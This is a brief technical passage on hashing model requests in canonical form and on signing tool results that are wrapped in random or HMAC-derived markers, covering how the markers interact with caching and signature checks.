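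A signature check can accept harmless differences in text by using a canonical form, but the cache requires identical text. docs.rs' *llm-message-hash* documents a small library that puts model requests into canonical form. It sorts the fields, leaves out those that do not affect the meaning, such as cache settings, and computes a SHA-256 hash. Two requests with the same hash can therefore still fail to share a cache entry.

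A random marker is inside the message's text, so sorting fields does not remove it. If the signature covers the wrapped text, redrawing the marker invalidates the signature. The application can sign the tool result before adding the markers, or store the wrapped text and sign that. An HMAC-derived marker also works if its inputs and key stay the same. If the application signs before adding the markers, a valid signature shows only that the tool result is unchanged, so a separate test must check that the markers are rendered correctly.
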